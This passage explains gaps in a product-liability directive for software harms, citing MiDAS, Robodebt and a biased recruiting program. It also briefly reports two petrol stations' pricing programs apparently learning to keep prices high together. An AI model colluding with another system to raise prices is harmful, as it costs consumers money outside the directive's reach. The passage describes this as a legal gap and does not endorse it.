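The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not have helped most of the people whom MiDAS and Robodebt falsely accused, or a woman who lost a job because a recruiter followed a biased program. It also does not help when the harm comes from several products that all work as their makers promised. A motorist who pays too much because two petrol stations' programs have learned to keep prices high has lost only money, and would struggle to show that either program was defective.
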